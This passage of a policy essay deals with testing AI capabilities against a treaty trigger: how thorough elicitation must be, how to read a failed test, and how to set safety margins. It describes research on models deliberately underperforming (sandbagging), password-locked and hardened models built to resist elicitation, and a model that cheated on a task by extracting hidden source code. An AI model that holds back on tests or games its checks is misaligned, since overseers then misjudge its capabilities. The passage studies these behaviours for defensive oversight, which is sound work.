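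Developers may object that this unfairly restricts a model because of what other people might invent. The objection is strong when the restriction is a halt to training and the model is secure, because the authorised body can wait and test again. An open release is different because the developer chooses to give up any chance of responding later. Delaying a release is also a much lighter burden than halting training. Even so, the forecast should cover only continued progress in known kinds of enhancement.

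New scaffolds would also improve the open models that people already have. Before blocking a release, the authorised body should make the same forecast for those models, because blocking it would achieve little if they would reach the trigger at about the same time.

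## What thorough elicitation requires, and what a failed test then shows

One genuine success within the clause's limits is enough for a finding of "met", but a failure is harder to interpret. If a model completes only 33 of the 50 treaty tasks, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

### From "did not" to "cannot"

Under the ten-engineer clause, "not met" means that the model cannot reach 80% by any method the clause allows. A score of 66% shows only that it did not reach 80% in the test. To get from "did not" to "cannot", the body needs four premises:

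1. The testers tried the relevant methods, or a good sample of them.
2. They fixed the failures that were easy to fix.
3. The model was not holding back.
4. The tasks could register the capability, so a model that had it would have passed.

If any of these four premises is false, a capable model could still score 66%. Even if each premise has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is only about a two in three chance that all four are true, so the argument can still be weak.

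Even then the conclusion isn't certain, because ten engineers could write any of thousands of scaffolds in 60 days, and no test covers them all. The body is generalising from the methods its testers tried to the ones they didn't, so it needs some idea of how likely the model still is to have the capability after a failed test.

### How likely the capability still is

Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model can reach the trigger. Let m be the miss rate, which is the probability that a capable model scores below the trigger anyway. If a model without the capability always scores below the trigger, Bayes' rule gives:

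probability of the capability after a failed test = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 30%. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have the capability. If a test missed half of them, 150 capable models would fail along with the 700 that lack the capability, so about 18% of the models that failed (150 of 850) would be capable. If the test missed only a tenth, the share would be about 4% (30 of 730). The table shows the same calculation for other assumed numbers.

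| Probability before the test | Test misses 50% | Test misses 10% | Test misses 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 18% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 54% | 19% | 4% |

The starting probability matters as much as the quality of the test. If a developer's last model scored 78% and the new one had far more training, 70% may be a fairer starting point than 30%. If the new model then fails a test that misses a tenth of capable models, there is still a 19% chance that it has the capability. Rival delegations will probably never agree on the starting probability, p, but they are more likely to agree on the miss rate, m, because testers can partly measure it.

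Repeating a test helps only if the causes of failure vary. Two independent tests that each miss half of the capable models would together miss a quarter, which lowers the remaining probability that the model is capable from 18% to about 10%. But if the scaffold cuts off long instructions, every repeat has the same fault and the probability hardly changes. A test by a second team with its own scaffold therefore gives stronger evidence than a second run by the first team.

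### Trying the relevant methods

METR published guidelines in March 2024 that set a minimum for elicitation. Testers should fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. That scaffold should at least provide a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should report the one that does best. The guidelines also say that a new model should not do noticeably worse than older ones at basics such as following instructions. If it does, the testers have probably set it up badly.

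The UK AI Security Institute summarises its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, work through the prompting techniques that might help, and report the methods that didn't work. The Institute reports these negative results partly to avoid duplicated effort, but a treaty body would need them as evidence that testers tried more than the first scaffold. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as "evolving norms", so a list of required methods in a treaty would soon be out of date.

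Trying many methods creates the problem of lucky scores described earlier, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to tune on one set of tasks and report results from another. Its July 2026 guidance adds a third set of two to five tasks for early experiments by hand. No task should appear in more than one set, and testers should not look at the evaluation tasks while tuning. Splitting the fifty treaty tasks by the usual percentages would leave too few for the final score. But the Network notes that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more than its share of the tasks, so the body could write extra tasks for tuning and keep all fifty for evaluation.

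Outside testers seldom have time for all this. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days when it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and it used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The ten engineers in the treaty clause, working full time for 60 days, would put in more than 3,000 hours. A body with access for 10 business days could not claim to have matched that effort.

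### Fixing what is easy to fix

A model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. METR sorts failures into three kinds and treats each differently.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on almost any task | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
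| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Try to improve it on the practice tasks, then let remaining failures stand |
| Trade-off: easy to fix for one task, but the fix may hurt others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fix it during the final test, or fix it on the practice tasks and let remaining failures stand |

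METR gives some signs that a failure is spurious: an attentive person with no specialist knowledge could spot and correct it, and the same mistake recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, a little training could correct this, but a model that overestimates some and underestimates others probably has a real weakness.

How testers treat trade-offs could decide a capability finding. Suppose the 17 failures in the treaty test include five spurious failures, four trade-offs and eight real failures. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises the score from 33 tasks to 38, or 76%. If the testers also fix the trade-offs during the final test, and the model completes all four tasks, it reaches 42, or 84%, and the body finds "met". If they work only on the practice tasks, and the fixes help with just one of the four, the model reaches 39,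 or 78%, and the body finds "not met". METR's guidelines permit both approaches.

For a misuse trigger, the test seems to match the threat more closely if testers can change the scaffold during it in ways that help on the task at hand but could hurt on others. An intruder who wants to break into one particular network can adapt the scaffold to that network and doesn't care whether the change would hurt elsewhere. But testers who know the solution may build part of it into their changes, so the treaty could limit them to changes that someone without the solution might make.

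Testers also need a rule for when to stop. METR recommends that they keep working on the practice tasks until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. A reviewer can then read the transcripts of the final test and check that each failed run has an explanation that fits the rules. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. METR regards a drop in the total score after testers exclude or rerun some attempts as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

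When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or confirmed that failures fall naturally into the three kinds. It described its recommendations as informed guesses. Sorting failures this way is still useful to a treaty body because testers must give a reason for each failure, and another expert can dispute that reason.

### Checking whether a model is holding back

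A model may do badly on purpose because someone trained it to, or perhaps because it has worked out that a low score suits its goals. The Network also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Redwood Research describes two ways to argue that a model is performing as well as it can. Testers can prompt a version that the developer has trained to help with any request. If that training included some dangerous tasks, it has probably removed any general reluctance to do harm, but it may not have removed underperformance confined to a few important tests. Testers can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. They must then argue that any underperformance also occurred during the training, and that the training removed it.

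Redwood Research points out that selective underperformance is difficult to hide. A model that does badly on only a few tasks will have an odd pattern of results, and if it does badly on many, ordinary training is likely to correct the behavior. But testers can notice an odd pattern only if they know what a normal one looks like, and for unusual skills they may not.

#### Planting a capability and looking for it

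Researchers can test these arguments by deliberately hiding a capability in a model. They usually train the model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to confirm that the model still has the capability, then measure how much of it other methods recover without the password.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods in this way. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, failed.

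Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because a nudge is the wrong operation. They record the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it underperforms, and find the direction v (a vector of length one) in which the two differ. At a few layers of the model, they then replace the activity h with:

h − (h · v)v + tv

This replaces whatever amount of v is present with t, the amount found in honest answers. In one closely examined model, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way from its locked level to its honest one, and then rose sharply. A tester who tried a small change and saw no improvement could easily have concluded that the model had no hidden capability.

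The table gives results for eleven locked models and for one that the researchers hardened with further training, so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. Each figure is the share of the hidden performance that a method recovered on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Eleven locked models | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% | 19% or less |
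| Setting the activity to its honest value | 94% to 101% | −11% |
| Setting the same activity to zero | 6% to 101% | 19% or less |
| Adding random noise to the model | 0% to 3% | not reported |

The hardened model still had the capability, since it scored almost as well as the original when given the password. Removing the hardening also restored the ordinary lock, which the same methods could open. Under a treaty, the submitting party gains from a finding of "not met" and could harden a model deliberately. Access to the final weights might not be enough to uncover this, but access to earlier versions could be.

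*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) is less encouraging about fine-tuning. It used versions of Mistral with and without training to follow instructions. Its figures are accuracy on the test itself, so they aren't directly comparable with the shares recovered by Le and colleagues.

| Method | Locked, untrained for instructions | Locked, trained for instructions | Hardened, untrained for instructions | Hardened, trained for instructions |
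|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Putting five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Editing networks of attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| Adding random noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

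On both ordinary locks, five examples in the prompt did better than either kind of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning is usually considered the stronger method. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between repeated trials, with standard deviations of up to 17 points. The two studies used different models and may have trained them differently, which could explain why only one found fine-tuning reliable. For a treaty body, a note that testers "tried fine-tuning" is therefore weak evidence unless it gives the settings and the number of runs. Since the best method also varied from column to column, testers should try simple methods as well as resource-intensive ones.

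#### When testers don't know what is hidden

In these experiments the researchers knew which models had a hidden capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic withheld this information from the testers by splitting into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on some tests. The blue team then had to work out which models had been trained this way.

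The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three models that were not underperforming. The red team had made detection harder by training the underperformers to imitate a weaker model's outputs and by giving some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

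The blue team then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a test task brought both underperformers back to full performance. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training them on demonstrations from tests on which they hadn't been underperforming. The successful training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

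That last difficulty matters less for a capability finding than for an accusation of cheating, because the body needs to know what the named actor could get from the model, whether or not anyone hid that capability. The body does still need correct demonstrations of the dangerous tasks. The security testers who timed the treaty's eight-hour tasks could supply demonstrations of those, but nobody could write one for a task that no human can do.

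#### What planted capabilities say about the miss rate

Testers can also use planted capabilities to estimate m. If they recover all the capabilities hidden in eleven independently chosen models, the true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.76¹¹ is about 0.05. To show that it is below 10%, they would need 29 successes in a row.

Those figures hold only if the planted models resemble the one under test. Le and colleagues used much the same kind of lock in all eleven, and a collection of hardened models would have produced a very high miss rate. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that hold back for reasons of their own. Most of the experiments also used questions with clear answers, whereas the treaty concerns long attacks on networks. The kind of task can greatly change the result. Le and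 colleagues tested the hardened model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, and appeared to recover 89% of its hidden performance on multiple choice but only 35% when they required coherent text.

A treaty body could still estimate how often its testers miss a capability by having a separate team hide hacking skills in models and send them to the testers unannounced. METR suggests using a model with a deliberately hidden capability, called a locked model, as one check on an evaluation procedure. If the testers missed three out of ten, it would be unreasonable to treat their "not met" findings as if the miss rate were 2%.

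### Whether the tasks could register the capability

A capable model can fail because the task is broken. METR lists cases such as a missing file, incorrect automatic scoring and a website that blocks bots. A task may also depend on information that the human participants had but the model didn't. Running an older model with known abilities through the same test can expose some of these faults.

Cheating makes a failure harder to classify. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If testers count such a run as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do, but if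 they count it as a failure, they may record an inability that the run doesn't demonstrate, since the model never had to solve the problem properly. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat, so it is better to close the loophole, change the prompt and run the task again. For a hacking trigger, extracting the source code might itself be evidence of skill.

Tests also stop showing differences between models once the models can do nearly everything in them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By March, Cotra considered METR's newer task set nearly saturated and wrote that different levels of capability had become very hard to tell apart.

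METR's next update came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the tests now include some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

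Longer tasks let a test separate strong models again, but the human times for them are estimates, so any trigger set in hours is less exact. Open-ended tasks are a problem for elicitation because, as Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. Testers have less to train the model on, so elicitation is likely to be least effective on the tasks where models look weakest. A low mark for judgement is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a low mark for programming.

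Saturated tests can still support some findings. If a model completes nearly all of the treaty's eight-hour tasks, the body can find that it meets an eight-hour trigger. But if the trigger were 40 hours and the longest task took 12, a model could complete every task and the body would still have no basis for finding that it did or didn't meet the trigger. The tests therefore need tasks shorter and longer than the trigger, and someone has to keep adding harder ones. Old results can remain useful after the tasks change. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new figures generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

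### What official guidance covers

The Network's July 2026 guidance does not cover the treaty's tasks. It excludes tests of AI agents, the interpretation of results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps human users. The Network considers many of its practices suitable for agent tests, but refers testers elsewhere for matters such as scaffold design. The documents it recommends include NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

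NIST's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". The Network takes three test-design principles from NIST's document: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Comparability can conflict with elicitation, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. The Network's solution is to score all models the same way but let prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do, as it is for a training trigger.

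Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, testers must show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the Network notes (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3). In the treaty test, internal validity would mean that the score reflects the model's hacking ability and not a fault in the scaffold. External validity would mean that the result carries over to real networks. Another team could check reproducibility by repeating the test from the records.

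### What an elicitation record should contain

Whoever has to produce it, the record should let an expert from another state check each of the four premises without taking the testers' word for it. Combining the existing guidance with the problems above, it would contain at least:

- the claim under test, including the named actor, budget and date, and a plan that the testers fixed before they received the model
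- the exact version of the model, the company or system that ran it, the state of its safeguards, and the access the testers had to its weights and earlier versions
- every method and setting tried, including those that the testers discarded, with the reason for each change, its effect on the score, and the hours and money spent
- any relevant method that the testers did not try, and why
- the division of tasks into exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets, with the scores on each, since a much higher score on the tuning tasks suggests that the scaffold suits only those tasks
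- an explanation of every failed run in the final test, the kind of failure, and any attempt to fix it
- the results of fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, and the share of planted capabilities that the same team recovered with the same methods
- evidence that the tasks work, such as results from an older model and from people, along with the rules for handling cheating
- full logs of what the model received and produced, labelled to show which runs were for debugging, tuning or the final score.

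The logs would contain working attacks on computer systems, so the body might have to let foreign experts read them in a secure room instead of sending out copies.

METR also suggests that testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Such a declaration is easy to make, so METR suggests checking it later by asking another team to try to improve the performance. The body could run this check on a random sample of its "not met" findings. If the second team regularly gained ten points, the body would know that its testers were stopping too soon, and roughly by how much.

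## How to set an elicitation margin, and whether to use one

If second teams regularly get scores ten points higher than the authorised body's on models it has cleared, the body could add ten points to its next result as an elicitation margin. States need to agree on the calculation before they know whose model it will affect.

### Forms a margin can take

The simplest margin is a fixed multiple, such as multiplying every measured time horizon by three. Multiples don't work for percentage scores, since a model that completes 66% of the tasks can't complete three times as many. Adding a fixed number of points also fails near the top of the scale, where 15 more points would raise a score of 90% to 105%.

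In an example protocol from March 2024, METR proposed a scale on which a buffer of fixed size makes more sense. METR sorts tasks into levels, and tasks at each level take people about four times as long as those at the level below. A model's total level L is the sum of its success rates across the levels, and its horizon in hours is:

H = 4^L / 60

A buffer of one level would multiply the horizon by four, raising a two-hour horizon to eight hours. METR had not confirmed by experiment that the scale rises smoothly as models improve.

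A lower alert level changes the threshold for action without adjusting the test result. If the treaty's trigger is eight hours, an alert at two hours has the same effect as multiplying every result by four, except that an alert can lead to a milder response than a halt, such as further tests. It also relies on models spending some time between the two levels, an assumption that Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, consider impossible to justify at present.

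The body could instead take a range from a capability curve. AISI's figures for one recent model were about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and four hours with 50 million. At 100 million tokens, a power law through those two points gives 6.1 hours, while adding a fixed number of hours for each tenfold increase in tokens gives 4.8. Both are below the eight-hour threshold, so "not met" looks safe for a user with that budget. At 500 million tokens the estimates are 16 hours and 6.6, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the curve can't be used to decide the finding. Such a range is useful just beyond the largest budget that testers tried, and it doesn't account for a better scaffold.

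A margin can also include a forecast of gains made after the finding, but available forecasts vary too widely to justify stopping a secure model's training.

### What developers and the EU do now

Under METR's protocol, evaluators run the model on the tasks, combine the results into a horizon, adjust that horizon for further elicitation or training, and compare the result with a threshold. The adjustment depends on what the developer is deciding. A developer planning a larger training run has to allow for the larger model, while one planning to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by others.

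The protocol gives no standard size for the adjustment. It refers to METR's rough study of GPT-4, in which better scaffolds and tools added eight points. METR did offer a deliberately cautious threshold of a one-hour horizon. It thought that if a model was below this, even training a successor with four times the effective compute was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Leading models' horizons are now well over an hour, so the threshold no longer helps in assessing them.

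Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) builds in a margin by setting "alert thresholds" that are "marginally earlier" than the critical capability levels at which a model could pose a severe risk. This safety buffer is mainly meant to stop a model from reaching a critical level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind separately acknowledges that others may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect others to try significantly harder than it does.

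DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives no size for the buffer. According to *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, a critique of the first version, there was once a figure of at least six times the effective compute. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed a later version for the organisation SaferAI, found no quantified safety margin and criticised the framework's reliance on discretionary wording. They think thresholds should include margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, similarly criticises the current version for still depending on internal judgement with little external accountability.

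When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. That is reasonable for a company correcting a badly placed threshold, but a treaty party with the same freedom could move the threshold each time one of its models reached it.

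The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires developers that sign it to include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations", and for changes in the sources of risk, such as "capability improvements after the time of assessment".

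The wording mentions under-elicitation only as an example. It requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number, unit or method of calculation. Developers must give details of their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, so officials can at least ask how a company arrived at its figure.

The code requires strong elicitation as well as a margin, so the margin covers the doubt that remains after a serious test. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques and at least match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must account for the extra uncertainty. METR (2025) likewise lists state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins together in a template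 for company policies based on the code.

### Guard bands in ordinary measurement

Laboratories that check products against limits have long used a kind of margin, which *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) explains. This guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reproduces a document better known as JCGM 106.

Suppose the legal limit for mercury in waste water is 10 nanograms per litre, and a laboratory's readings have a standard uncertainty of 0.5. If the laboratory passes every sample that reads below 10, a sample that reads 9.99 has almost a 50% chance of breaking the limit. The laboratory can reduce that risk by passing only samples that read 9 or less, which leaves a guard band from 9 to 10. The international standard ISO 14253-1 sets the default width of a guard band at two standard uncertainties, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing an item at or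 below 2.3% if errors follow a normal distribution.

A guard band can also protect the person under suspicion. In one of OIML's examples, police use a radar with a relative uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. The direction of the band matters because reducing one kind of error increases the other.

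The same calculation works for the fifty treaty tasks. A model whose long-run success rate is exactly 80% would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 points, so the default guard band is about 11.3 points. A body worried about missed triggers would find "not met" only if the model completed 34 tasks or fewer. A body worried about false triggers would find "met" only if it completed 46 or more. Between 35 and 45 tasks, it is sensible to test again, but a treaty that allows only two findings would need a separate provision for retesting.

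Even under the rule designed to prevent missed triggers, the model's score of 33 tasks would lead to a finding of "not met", although it completed 41 with a better scaffold. OIML assumes that laboratories have already corrected their results for every significant systematic effect they recognise. An elicitation gap is largely systematic, since a poor scaffold usually lowers the score. A treaty body should therefore correct for the gap it expects, then allow for uncertainty in the correction.

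### The eight-hour trigger with a margin

One possible correction is to multiply the measured horizon by seven, the ratio AISI found between horizons at 50 million and 2.5 million tokens. A two-hour horizon at the smaller budget then becomes 14 hours, which is above the eight-hour trigger, so the finding is "met". Dividing the trigger by seven, to about 1.1 hours, gives the same result.

A body would rarely know the factor so exactly. Suppose it tests with a budget larger than 2.5 million tokens, so it expects a smaller gap, but has doubts about the scaffold. It might describe the factor with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the factor's logarithm is normally distributed. For illustration, assume a median of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the natural logarithm. The factor then has a 95% probability of being between about 0.8 and 12, with a small chance that it is below 1, meaning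 that the test overstated what the model can do.

A model measured at two hours reaches the eight-hour trigger if the factor is at least 4. The chance of that is:

P(factor ≥ 4) = 1 − Φ(ln(4/3) / 0.7) = 1 − Φ(0.41) ≈ 34%

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The median estimate of the model's reachable horizon is six hours, so the model is more likely to be below the trigger than above it. Whether to halt training also depends on how bad each mistake would be.

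Let p be the chance that the model has the capability, M the cost of a missed trigger and F the cost of a false one. Continuing has an expected cost of p × M and halting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Halting is therefore the better choice when:

M / F > (1 − p) / p

At 34%, the right-hand side is about 1.9, so halting is better if a missed trigger would be more than about twice as bad as a false one. The table applies the same assumptions to other results.

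| Measured horizon | Chance of reaching eight hours | Halting is better if M / F exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2% | 41 |
| 1 hour | 8% | 11 |
| 2 hours | 34% | 1.9 |
| 3 hours | 57% | 0.8 |
| 4 hours | 72% | 0.4 |

Even a fixed margin implies a judgement about how bad a missed trigger is compared with a false one. Under these assumptions, the factor has an 11% chance of exceeding seven, so negotiators who put the line at 1.1 hours are acting as if a missed trigger were nearly eight times as bad as a false one. The default guard band of two standard uncertainties would put the line at about 40 minutes, which only makes sense if a missed trigger is more than 40 times as bad. That convention works well for steel gauges with small errors, but it becomes extreme when the uncertainty is this large.

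The result also depends heavily on the assumed median, which delegations would have good reason to dispute. With a median of 2, the chance that a model measured at two hours reaches the trigger falls to 16%, and with a median of 4 it rises to 50%.

Negotiators can partly control how much harm a missed or false trigger does. If findings expire after six months, a missed trigger leaves less time for harm before the next test. If the first consequence of a positive finding is a 30-day pause, a false trigger does less damage than it would under an open-ended halt. OIML treats the choice of limits as a matter of business or policy, and the same applies here. Testers can estimate p, but governments have to decide how to value M and F.

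### Testing harder instead of adding a margin

A margin makes little sense where testers could close the gap at modest cost. At AISI's highest price of $60 for a run of 50 million tokens, five attempts at each of the fifty treaty tasks would cost $15,000. A body that ran a cheaper test and multiplied the result by seven would risk a false trigger to save less than that.

The cost formula can also show how much a better test would be worth. Suppose a false trigger costs F, a missed one costs five times as much, and the measured horizon is two hours. The expected cost is then 1.7F for continuing and 0.66F for halting. A perfect test beforehand would avoid both mistakes, so it would be worth up to 0.66F. A real test is imperfect and therefore worth less, but even an expensive investigation can cost less than an unnecessary halt.

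Under one rule that OIML describes, inspectors of measuring instruments use the measured error without a guard band if the expanded uncertainty (usually two standard uncertainties) is no more than a third of the largest error allowed. A treaty could set a similar condition for elicitation. Testers might have to use the full budget, several scaffolds and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, and recover at least 90% of planted capabilities. If they met this standard, the body would use the measured result without a margin; if they didn't, it could not find "not met".

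METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's performance. If a developer's team tries for a month and finds little improvement, METR considers this moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. Some doubt would remain even if the same team kept working, because it may have overlooked a simple trick, and later research may make large gains easy.

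Barnett and Thiergart would replace a numerical margin with a written argument. Developers would list the assumptions behind their evaluations, including adequate elicitation, and justify each one to outside experts. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. This avoids false precision about elicitation doubts, but it is a very demanding rule. Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about eliciting autonomous capabilities, so the rule could stop most frontier training over loss-of-control risks, whatever the test results.

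For the eight-hour hacking trigger, it is better to require strong elicitation first and use a margin only for gaps that testing can't practically close. The margin should shrink as testers cover more of the methods the agreement counts. For example, a body that has tested at 50 million tokens doesn't need to apply a factor for the difference between 2.5 million and 50 million.

### Where to put the margin

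Negotiators can place a margin in the finding, in the trigger level or in the decision to halt.

If the margin is in the finding, the body reports an adjusted horizon of 14 hours instead of the two hours it measured. Experts can fit the margin to the quality of each test without amending the treaty. But "met" then covers both a model that has broken into the networks and one that might be able to. A developer could fairly complain that the body had announced a capability nobody had seen.

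Putting the margin in the trigger level is more transparent. States negotiate once, the treaty sets the line at 1.1 hours, and testers compare their measurements with it. But the line is right for only one way of testing. If testers later move from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a model with a horizon of two hours at the larger budget would trigger a halt, even though the line was meant to catch models that could reach eight. Correcting the error would require an amendment, and any party that benefited from the error could refuse to agree to one.

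The third option is to leave the result and the trigger unchanged and publish the measured horizon, the body's estimate of the gap and the resulting chance that the model reaches eight hours. A rule agreed in advance then determines the response. For example, if states consider a missed trigger twice as bad as a false one, training stops when the chance exceeds one third. The model measured at two hours has a 34% chance, so its training would stop, though only by a narrow margin.

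This seems the best place for the margin because it keeps the evidence separate from the political judgement about costs. The EU code also applies its safety margin at this stage, when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. But the rule has to be automatic. If a council of states could debate each case, a party facing a halt would contest the estimate, the costs and the response all at once.

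Negotiators should apply the margin only once, either to the test results or to the treaty's line. Suppose the treaty has already lowered its line by a factor of seven, to 1.1 hours, and testers also multiply every result by seven. A model would then trigger a halt at a measured horizon of about ten minutes, because 10 minutes × 7 is roughly 1.1 hours, and the combined factor would be 49.

Double counting can also happen less visibly. Experts might believe the danger begins at 30 hours but recommend a trigger of eight hours to be safe. If they lowered it partly to allow for weak elicitation, a later margin for weak elicitation would count the same allowance twice. The treaty should therefore record what its trigger level already allows for.

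Setting separate margins for separate problems is legitimate, but multiplying their worst cases exaggerates the total. Suppose three independent sources of error each have a median effect of zero and could double the horizon at the upper end of their 95% ranges. Multiplying the three gives a factor of eight, but all three errors are very unlikely to be that large together. If the errors are lognormal, the upper end of their combined 95% range is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3.

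### Objections to using a margin

Critics can reasonably say that a margin suggests false precision. METR's GPT-4 study found an eight-point gain, but if the errors in its two scores were independent, the true gain could have been anywhere from roughly zero to 17 points. A treaty that adopted "eight points" would give a rough research result more authority than it deserves, and the median of 3 used above has even less support.

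But leaving out the margin means treating the gap as exactly zero, which is hard to defend for a test with a small budget and one scaffold. When the evidence is poor, it is better to publish a range and revise it as second teams retest models. METR suspects that most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. Refining a margin from a factor of 3 to 3.2 is of little value if nobody knows whether the danger begins at eight hours or at thirty.

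False triggers are a more practical worry. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a sevenfold margin brings a halt forward by about 13 months. If the true factor is three, the halt comes nearly six months too early. Parties that stop training several times for models that turn out to be harmless may not comply the next time.

A graded response would reduce this drawback. If a model crossed the line once the margin was added, the developer could be required to allow a fuller test within 30 days and to postpone any larger training run until the test was finished. The developer would have to halt fully if the model reached the trigger in that test, or if the remaining chance that it could do so was still above the agreed level. METR similarly suggests that the right response to a worrying result will often be to pause and develop better tests before taking expensive precautions. It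 also warns that a developer under pressure might design the new tests to get the answer it wants, so under a treaty the authorised body should control them.

A margin could also reward rivals who exaggerate. A state that is behind in AI gains if the leading developer has to stop, so its experts have a reason to argue for a factor of 12, while the leader's experts have a reason to argue for 1.5, and both could cite real studies. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over corrections to seismic estimates of nuclear tests.

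Fixing the formula in advance reduces the problem, because a delegation can no longer choose the factor after seeing the score. The treaty could also require anyone who claims a larger gap to demonstrate it on the model itself or on a comparable one. Neither rule makes the margin neutral. If the same country has the most capable model every year, that country bears nearly all of the burden and will probably want something in return.

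The hardest objection to answer is that gaps differ by domain and change as models improve. Extra tokens hardly changed results on the medical questions in HealthBench, but they increased time horizons on hacking tasks sevenfold. A single factor would be far too large for the medical questions and possibly too small for hacking. A separate factor for each capability would help, but some dangerous capabilities have too few published tests to support one.

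A gap that grows over time is harder to correct for. If AISI's trends continued, with horizons doubling every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens and growing 60% faster at 50 million, the gap between the two budgets would widen from a factor of seven to about 20 in a year. This extrapolates from a short trend, but it suggests that a factor written into a treaty would soon be out of date. The body would have to estimate the gap again for each new generation of models, which would take much of the work of a thorough test.

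### Limiting computing instead

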